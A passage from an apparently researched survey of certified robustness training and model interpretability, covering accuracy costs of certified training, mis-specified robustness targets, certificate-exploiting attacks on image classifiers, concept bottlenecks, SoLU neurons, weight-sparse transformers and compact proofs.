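De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four kinds of certified training. Certified training was usually less accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, by up to 25 and 15 percentage points respectively on CIFAR-10 and up to 35 and 20 on TinyImageNet. On MNIST, however, the best certified method was more robust than adversarial training when the limit on the attack applied to each pixel separately.

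The comparison didn't include SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP, which probably explains much of the difference from CTBENCH. In CTBENCH, plain IBP's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 16 points below that of adversarial training, but MTL-IBP's is only 5 points below. The comparison's harsher conclusion is fair for the older methods but overstated for the newer ones.

To investigate when the gap grows, De Bartolomeis and colleagues also trained small networks to tell apart points on two nested spheres in ten dimensions. Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap to about 30 points on unaltered inputs and 35 on attacked ones. The gap also widened when they used a larger epsilon or allowed changes in directions that lead more directly to the other class. They argue that a tight space between classes requires a boundary with more bends, which makes more neurons unstable and the relaxation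 looser. This fits all three results, but the evidence is correlational because they could not change the number of unstable neurons alone.

The group's 2022 workshop paper, *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, also reported that certified networks were less fair than adversarially trained ones. The group's 2023 comparison covers only errors on unaltered and attacked images. Lower fairness would matter a great deal in practice, since a network could have good certified accuracy overall and still fail badly on some classes, but there is little evidence for it here.

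In other experiments, researchers found that certified training can make networks more robust. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) studied a fault in a form of adversarial training that saves compute by using single-step attacks. The network sometimes learns to resist those attacks while its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to about zero. Adding an interval term to the training objective prevented the collapse. In some settings, the resulting network matched or beat one trained against five-step attacks. With shallower networks and longer training, plain IBP outperformed training against ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10 at large values of epsilon.

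These results required tuning for accuracy under attack, whereas most work on certified training tunes for provable robustness. They also depend on which adversarial training method is used for comparison. In CTBENCH, SABR reaches 36.11% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above PGD training's 35.93%, but EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reaches 42.48%. Certified training can therefore help against attacks that nobody has proved anything about, but the best adversarial training still does better.

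### Newer results and how far to trust them

The two best recent attempts to reduce the loss of accuracy both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. De Palma trained the teacher on attacked images, then trained the student to copy the teacher's internal representation and also minimise a mixture of attack and interval errors. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about a point and certified accuracy barely changed.

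Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead trained the student to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each class. At 2/255, the student reached 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% accuracy on unaltered images. It scored 4 points below its teacher under attack and 9.5 points below on unaltered images. At 8/255, the gap on unaltered images was almost 20 points.

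A different architecture has worked better at that larger epsilon. SortNet is a network whose outputs can never change by more than its inputs do. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it certifies 40.39% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, against 35.84% for their own method, and its natural accuracy is also slightly higher. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this epsilon. But SortNet does considerably worse at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

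Small differences between these methods' results may not be reliable. When Melis and colleagues ran De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost 5 points below the figure De Palma had reported for one network. They acknowledge that more tuning might close some of the gap.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that the usual way of comparing methods is flawed. Each method has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, yet researchers normally report one configuration. At 2/255, for example, De Palma's method has about 2.4 points more natural accuracy than that of Melis and colleagues but 0.65 points less certified accuracy, so neither is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts. A configuration belongs on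 the front if no other improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best configurations of four methods, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. Nearly all earlier published results were worse than some configuration on the new Pareto fronts. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved by more than a point in both natural and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of natural accuracy over the best published figures. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved by about 2 points on both measures. The CTBENCH figures therefore somewhat overstate how much accuracy is lost by making robustness provable, particularly where Mao and colleagues had tuned for certified rather than natural accuracy. At 8/255, however, the old and new methods were close together, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled.

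They also criticise a more basic and common fault, tuning settings on the same images used for the final test. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison so that others could compare results. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, every front got worse. The absolute accuracies reported in this field are therefore probably too high, although the gap between two methods may be less affected than either score.

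### The price, and what it leaves unexplained

Training a network to be provably robust to small changes in an image now reduces its natural accuracy considerably less than it used to. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, plain IBP has 21 points less natural accuracy than an adversarially trained network. The difference is 10 points for MTL-IBP and about 7 for De Palma's student compared with its own teacher. Certified accuracy also rose, from 56% to about 64%, so the later networks didn't gain natural accuracy by giving up provable robustness. The earlier training was more restrictive than it needed to be, as the approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues would suggest.

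At 8/255 the corresponding differences are 30, 24 and 23 points, so the loss of accuracy is unlikely to disappear soon. It is also substantial on harder images. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the natural accuracy of De Palma's student network was 12 points lower than its teacher's at an epsilon of only 1/255. These losses are good evidence that training for provable robustness has side effects.

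The experiments provide no evidence about whether designing for verification affects which properties get checked. The researchers chose local robustness before they trained anything, then compared ways of achieving it. They might be neglecting every other property even if making robustness provable had no drawbacks. Serious drawbacks could deter people from designing for verification, which would leave them more time to test other things.

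Xiao and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel because most of the literature did so. Mao and colleagues did the same because no deterministic certified training method worked at scale for other ways of measuring the change. The available tools therefore determined what Mao and colleagues studied, though only among versions of local robustness.

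## What certified robustness leaves out or makes worse

Certified accuracy is a sensible goal only if every image within epsilon of a test image should have the same label. On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.4 lets a black pixel rise to 0.4 and a white one fall to 0.6. That can fade one stroke of a digit and sketch in another. If people then see a different digit, a network with a certificate for the original image is guaranteed to misclassify the altered image.

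### When a small change alters the right answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe two ways a network $f$ can fail on an image $x^*$ that lies within epsilon of a correctly classified image $x$. In a sensitivity example, the network's answer changes although the right answer is assumed to stay the same. Ordinary attacks look for these, and certificates rule them out. In an invariance example, the right answer changes but the network's doesn't:

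$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $O$, the oracle, is the label people would give. Images that people can't read as any digit don't count.

The idea came from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They could replace the visible content of almost any ImageNet photograph without altering any of a network's 1,000 class probabilities. They put no limit on the size of the change. The networks had no robustness training, so ordinary networks are also insensitive to many changes that matter.

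A few months later, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) explained how robustness training could make this worse. A network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. A less extreme example is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust, but it can also make an image that people read as a one identical to another that they read as a four.

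Tramèr and colleagues call the underlying problem distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image of the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Pixel distances aren't aligned in this sense. Closing the gaps in a 3 turns it into an 8 but changes fewer pixels than shifting the 3 sideways, which leaves it a 3.

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to an image $x$ that changes its true class. If a network is robust only up to some $\epsilon$ below $\epsilon^*(x)$, a larger change that preserves the true class may still cause an error. If it is robust beyond $\epsilon^*(x)$, it must give the old label to some image whose true class has changed. With a misaligned distance, no choice of $\epsilon$ rules out both failures.

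A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that an aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. That label would always be right, because an image is closer to everything in its own class than to anything outside it. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, one could set the distance to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others. A team therefore can't fully specify "the same answer after every harmless change" without solving the task its network is meant to learn. It can still choose a very small epsilon, but the resulting specification, though probably correct, covers much less.

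### The test on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes. For each test digit, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test image to resemble that digit as closely as the limit allowed. They made 100 examples for each of two measures of distance, the number of pixels changed and the largest change to any pixel. One of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

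Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. At an epsilon of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the person on 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%, so even someone trying to turn one digit into another usually failed.

One of the networks came from CROWN-IBP, and its developers had proved it 87% accurate at an epsilon of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that epsilon, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

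Those last two figures mostly reflect how often the changes altered people's answers. A network that never changed its answer would also have scored about 63% and 12%. Comparing networks on the images that people relabelled is more informative. An undefended network (one with no robustness training) gave the new label for 51% of the relabelled automated images at 0.4, or about 19 of 37. The certified network departed from the original label on only four of the full 100, so it gave the new label for at most four of the 37.

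The table compares the undefended network with an adversarially trained one and with Binary-ABS, a defence that rounds pixels to black or white. Each cell gives the result at an epsilon of 0.3, then at 0.4.

| Network | Keeps the right label under ordinary attack | Agrees with people on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 0% | 33% / 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% / 7% | 0% / 16% |
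| Binary-ABS | 77% / 60% | 0% / 8% |

The results at 0.3 come from only 21 images, and the networks differ in architecture as well as training. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also trained networks that shared one architecture, with training epsilons from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training epsilon, the less often the network agreed with people on the relabelled images. Even networks trained at an epsilon below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

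The network trained at 0.2 resisted only 6% of ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance examples of that size. Beyond its training limit, it had become less responsive to real changes and gained almost no robustness. This is a side effect even if 0.2 is a reasonable limit for digits, because the damage appears on images that the specification doesn't cover.

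### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The proof for the CROWN-IBP network was sound. For 87% of the test images $x_0$, with label $y$, it established that $f(x) = y$ for every $x$ within 0.4 of $x_0$. A user wants $f(x) = O(x)$. The two are equivalent only if $O(x) = y$ throughout the region, which is often false at 0.4. A stronger verifier wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it has no access to $O$. Better training would make the problem worse, because each extra image that meets the specification may add more wrong answers. By contrast, better training methods have recovered part of the loss of natural accuracy described earlier.

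Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a network can ignore such large changes and still classify 99% of ordinary test digits correctly. The sign of one feature, $x_1 = \pm 1/2$, determines the true class. Another feature, $x_2 = \pm 1$, has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but matches it 99% of the time in, say, a dataset that someone has tidied up. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is 99% accurate on that dataset, and provably stays that accurate under any change of up to 0.99, because reversing the sign of $x_2$ takes a change of more than 1. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true class. The test set doesn't expose the problem because it was tidied in the same way.

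MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features can predict their labels. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't remove it. One possible repair was to train networks on digits that had been randomly rotated and shifted, so that they couldn't rely on such features. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at a large epsilon were still worse than an undefended network.

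Adversarially trained networks, which come with no proof of robustness, have the same fault, so the robustness target causes it, not the effort to make robustness provable. Verification may still help keep the target in use, since deterministic certified training at scale depends on that target. The experiment also used an unusually large epsilon of 0.4, or 102/255, which is almost 13 times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10.

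### Replications and larger tasks

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison with their own MNIST networks and the original study's handmade images. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised accuracy under ordinary attack from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered agreement with people on the handmade images from 80% to 57.9%. A network trained on both kinds of example at once, using 500 invariance examples labelled by ten people, reached 79% accuracy under attack and 71% agreement. If people supply the labels, much of the damage on digits is avoidable, with some loss of robustness. Labels from the original algorithm were often wrong, and training on them could ruin a network. These labelling errors don't undermine the original findings, which relied on human judges.

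The clearest evidence from a larger task is in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are small by current standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used SAFER, a certified training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms. This cut the success rate of synonym-swapping attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 10.6%. But replacing a single word with its opposite, which usually changes the right answer, left BERT's answer unchanged 63.3% of the time, up from 57.5%. For RoBERTa, this error rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%.

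Ordinary adversarial training barely affected the errors on opposites, but it also gave less protection against synonyms, with attacks on BERT succeeding 21.7% of the time. Because the methods weren't compared at equal robustness, certified training itself may not be the cause of the errors. Chen and colleagues also trained models to separate sentences from their opposites. This cut the errors on opposites to between 33% and 39%, well below those of normal training, but synonym attacks succeeded about 26% of the time. As with digits, identifying the neglected property and training for it helped a great deal but reduced the original robustness somewhat.

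There is good evidence that specifications for photographs can be wrong, but less evidence that certified training does harm as a result. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255 and showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. If so, 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would be undesirable. Today's networks are certified on at most about 40% of test images at that perturbation size, and these are presumably the clearer images, so fewer than a tenth of existing certificates may be affected.

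Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects on ImageNet photographs. They used a robust network to design changes of size 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and these altered about 90% of people's answers. However, the network was trained to resist changes of only size 3, so this doesn't show that its specification was wrong. No published experiment seems to test certified and ordinary networks on photographs whose true class has changed within the certified limit.

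Researchers have also tried to improve the specification. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classify the points of a graph from their features and links. They generated graphs from a known formula, so they could calculate when a change to the links made another class more likely. Every network they tested kept its answer beyond that point, even without robustness training. They also proved that if a specification requires the same answer only while the most likely class stays the same, a single classifier can have both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness. At least in this setting, the conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from the specification. But the improved specification requires knowing the true class after every change, which Lemma 4 shows is demanding for real tasks.

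Other researchers accept that the specification is imperfect. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to align a network's answers with people's during training, and reported the best results to that date on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 16/255. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies robustness to changes in meaning and includes the possible error in the certificate. It assumes that the real change stays within some distance $\delta$ of the specified one, then calculates how strong a change can be with the answer still guaranteed. This makes the weak point explicit, but no proof can establish the right value of $\delta$.

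### Uneven losses between classes

Randomised smoothing is a way to certify networks that are too large for the methods described so far. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If at least a share $p$ of noisy copies would get that answer, it can't change for any image within a distance

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $p = 0.99$, the certified distance is about 1.16 for a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and 2.33 for a $\sigma$ of 1. Anyone who wants larger certificates therefore has a reason to add more noise.

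*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) showed that randomized smoothing hurts accuracy on some classes far more than others. On CIFAR-10 with a $\sigma$ of 0.12, a smoothed network was 67% accurate on cats and 92% on cars. At a $\sigma$ of 1, it was 22% accurate on cats and 68% on ships, its best class. The average certified distance for correctly classified images tripled, from 0.34 to 1.07, so a developer who looked only at that average would see progress.

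The cause is partly geometric. If a class occupies a small region surrounded by others, most noisy copies of its images land outside that region and are misclassified. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. With two classes, a class that fills a ball of radius 1 disappears entirely at a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.651 in three dimensions, but at 0.141 in fifty. Training on noisy images enlarges such regions and makes the gaps much smaller, but doesn't close them. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image helped slightly more, while using 50 made the gaps worse.

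This is stronger evidence of unfairness than De Bartolomeis and colleagues' workshop result because it includes a mechanism that could explain the unfairness. Some of the gap would exist anyway, since a normal network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Researchers calculate certified accuracy on test images whose correct labels they know. Once a system is in use, the correct label is unknown, and a certificate means only that nearby images would get the same answer. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this. The attack makes a large but smooth change to an image, such as a gradual lightening or darkening, which people hardly notice. It chooses the change so that the new image lies well outside the original's certified region and the network gives the same wrong answer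 to every image near the new one. The verifier then correctly issues a certificate for that wrong answer.

On CIFAR-10, smoothed classifiers gave these images larger certified distances on average than they gave unaltered photographs (0.65 against 0.47 at $\sigma = 0.5$, for example). On ImageNet, this held only at the lowest noise level. With CROWN-IBP networks at 8/255, about 33% of the attack images received a certificate with a wrong label, while 28% to 29% of ordinary images received one with the right label. A user who treated certificates as a sign of correct labels would be badly misled during an attack. The experiment involved no such users, so it shows how reading too much into a certificate could be dangerous but not how often people do it.

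## Experiments on models built to be understood

A verifier can't check a property until someone specifies it. A person who understands how a model works may notice a fault that nobody thought to specify, so building models to be understood could widen what gets checked. But people might inspect the parts they understand and miss something important that the model does elsewhere.

### The case for readable models

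Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for building models this way. An interpretable model, in Rudin's sense, has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or reflects what experts know about the subject. For tables of data, this often means a model with few parts. One way to get one is to choose the model $f$ that minimises

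$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule lowers its error on the training data by at least one percentage point.

One model built to be understood predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors.

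Some faults are much easier to see in the short model. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three rules ignore it too, but anyone who reads them can see that. Long forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

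The usual alternative is to keep the complicated model and build a second one to explain it. Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to be identical to the original model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

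Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Readability widened what people checked in this case, although this is one practitioner's experience and not a controlled comparison.

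The argument is strongest where a person can read the whole model. Rudin proposed that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. That rule would affect courts and lenders but would have little effect on language models, because nobody has a readable model that writes software as well as they do.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

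Concept bottleneck models try to bring some of this readability to images. As Koh and colleagues (2020) define them in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, one part of the model, $g$, turns an image $x$ into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second part, $f$, makes the prediction from those scores alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

For an x-ray, one concept might be the presence of bone spurs, and the prediction might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor could correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues found that these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks, so making them readable seemed to reduce accuracy very little, if at all.

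Some of that accuracy may come from information leakage. Concept scores are usually decimals between 0 and 1, and the exact decimal can carry information about more than its own concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. Suppose the score for the first concept is 0.1 when neither is present and 0.3 when only the second is. Both scores correctly indicate that the first concept is absent, but $f$ can compute the answer from the first concept's score alone.

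*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment with handwritten digits that exposed leakage. The model had to determine whether a digit was odd or even from concept scores, with only two of the ten digits as concepts. If the scores recorded only whether the image showed one of those two digits, the model would have to guess on the other eight and be right about 60% of the time. Higher accuracy means that the scores also carry information about the other digits.

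Forcing each concept to be a yes or no doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021) found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about simple images like digits. Making the concepts uncorrelated didn't prevent leakage either. Another option is to train $f$ on the true concept labels rather than the scores, so that it can't learn to exploit the scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) instead penalize any information in a score beyond its own concept, and report that this makes the scores more interpretable.

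Leakage could defeat the kind of check Rudin wants. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition, and argues that an interpretable model would have exposed this. A concept bottleneck might not, because the word could slightly raise the score for bone spurs and $f$ could use the difference. A doctor who checked the scores would see nothing wrong. An ordinary network could have the same fault, but the doctor would have less reason to think they had ruled it out.

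In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) traced concept scores back to the images and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful in them. A score for wing colour, for instance, might not depend on the wing. This evidence is weaker than the digit experiment because it relies on the after-the-fact explanation methods that Rudin distrusts. But if the finding is right, a concept score can be accurate on test images for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

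A proof of local robustness doesn't have this weakness, because a sound verifier accounts for everything the network computes on the allowed inputs. Someone reading concept scores sees only part of what passes between $g$ and $f$.

### Neurons that looked clearer

Nobody can list in advance all the concepts a language model needs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried instead to make individual neurons in Anthropic's language models easier to read. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

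To discourage this, they replaced the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax turns a layer's activations into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. Multiplying each activation by its share barely changes (4, 0, 0, 0) but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. This weakens a feature spread over four neurons much more than a feature in a single neuron.

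By itself, this change made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With this step, the new models performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size, at every size tested up to about 50 billion parameters.

Some of the researchers measured readability by judging 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the text that activated it most strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of those activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance.

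Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models, but they quickly understood many early neurons in models with the change. One responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans.

But the LayerNorm that restored performance may also have hidden some features. When SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again before the next layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues read the activations before this rescaling, where such a feature would look negligible. They found theoretical and experimental evidence that features can be hidden this way, and concluded that SoLU may make some features even harder to interpret, although they still considered it a net improvement.

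They later lost confidence in the measure. A neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when it activates weakly, especially in a network designed to make the strong activations look clear. Optimising for the measure made it a worse guide to what the researchers wanted to know, as can happen when schools pay teachers by test scores.

Concept bottlenecks and SoLU both seemed to make models more readable without reducing performance, but in both, information could still pass through places that people weren't checking. A restriction that doesn't reduce performance may therefore not restrict much. This concern doesn't apply to Rudin's short rule lists, which contain nothing beyond the rules.

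Special designs may also be less necessary than Elhage and colleagues assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1, a closely studied image network. When Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron responses had one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise say that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

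If this holds up, designing networks for performance already makes them more readable, without a tradeoff. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and presents the idea as a working hypothesis. The 90% figure also depends on how one counts weak activations, and SoLU may have hidden features in those activations.

### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all the weights, or connections, are zero. Their aim was for a person to be able to trace a computation from start to finish, and they accepted a large loss of efficiency in return. Sparse weights also help verifiers, as Xiao and colleagues found with digit classifiers.

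The researchers trained small transformers, the usual design for language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The models began dense and became steadily sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in a sparse model has few connections, so it is difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

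Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. In another, it must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

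These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model relied on it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine it uses.

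A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two opening brackets appear in ten tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, the average is 0.2, against 0.1 for a single bracket. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list, and the model can mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Nobody had written a specification about long lists, so understanding one model revealed an untested fault in others.

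None of the 20 tasks concerns a behaviour that matters much for safety. Deception, refusal and goal-seeking appear only in a suggestion for future work. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose simple, unambiguous tasks. They then picked three circuits that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day. They selected both the tasks and the circuits for tractability, which is reasonable for a first test of a method.

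Sparsity also limits which behaviours anyone can study, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and there is little deception to investigate in a small model trained on Python. Certified training also makes an image classifier less accurate, but people can still test that classifier for other faults, whereas a sparse model may be too weak to have the faults that worry people most.

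When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and more readable. But they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of whether a quotation mark was single or double, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow set of examples, such as cases of deception. People could then choose a property for its importance and use sparsity only as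 a tool for studying it, but the two tests don't show that this would work for anything as complicated as deception.

One obstacle to wider checking is that people have mostly found circuits by choosing a task first. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could otherwise trace the bracket circuit, whose components have well over 1,000 connections to the rest of the network. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. If people could read a model weight by weight, they might find behaviours they hadn't thought to look for. However, one weight can take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining individual weights wouldn't be enough to explain the model.

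### Turning an explanation into a proof

Concept leakage and hidden features are both cases in which an explanation leaves something out. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to measure how much is missing. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, a researcher uses the explanation to write a verifier, which takes the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The guarantee is true even if the explanation is poor, but the guaranteed minimum is then lower or the proof longer.

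They tried it on small transformers trained to report the largest number in a list. Running a model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. But this takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each extra number in the list multiplies the runs by 64.

Suppose someone discovers that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. In an idealised version, the proof has to show that each number gets more attention than each smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons. It must also show that copying works and bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Understanding the model shortens the proof because the model gets many lists right for the same reason.

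Short proofs lose precision in the last step. If the explanation ignores ten small effects of size 0.1 with unrelated signs, they typically add up to about 0.3. A short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all ten are harmful and add up to 1. The guaranteed accuracy falls even though the model hardly ever makes an error that large. Calculating the effects separately would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof. Gross and colleagues call these effects structureless errors, and found that they compound through the model and are a key obstacle to short proofs.

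Compact proofs are a good test of whether people understand a model, because the effects a proof ignores loosen its bound. Information that leaked through a concept score would be one of those effects. A minute's look at a neuron's strongest activations would not show that anything had been missed.

The models had one layer and lacked the feedforward neurons that make large language models hard to interpret. Gross and colleagues couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The researchers suggest that larger models may require estimates of typical errors instead of worst-case limits, but these estimates would not be guarantees. The method also needs a precise specification, which is easy to write for finding the largest number in a list but not for honesty.

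### Why two laboratories changed course

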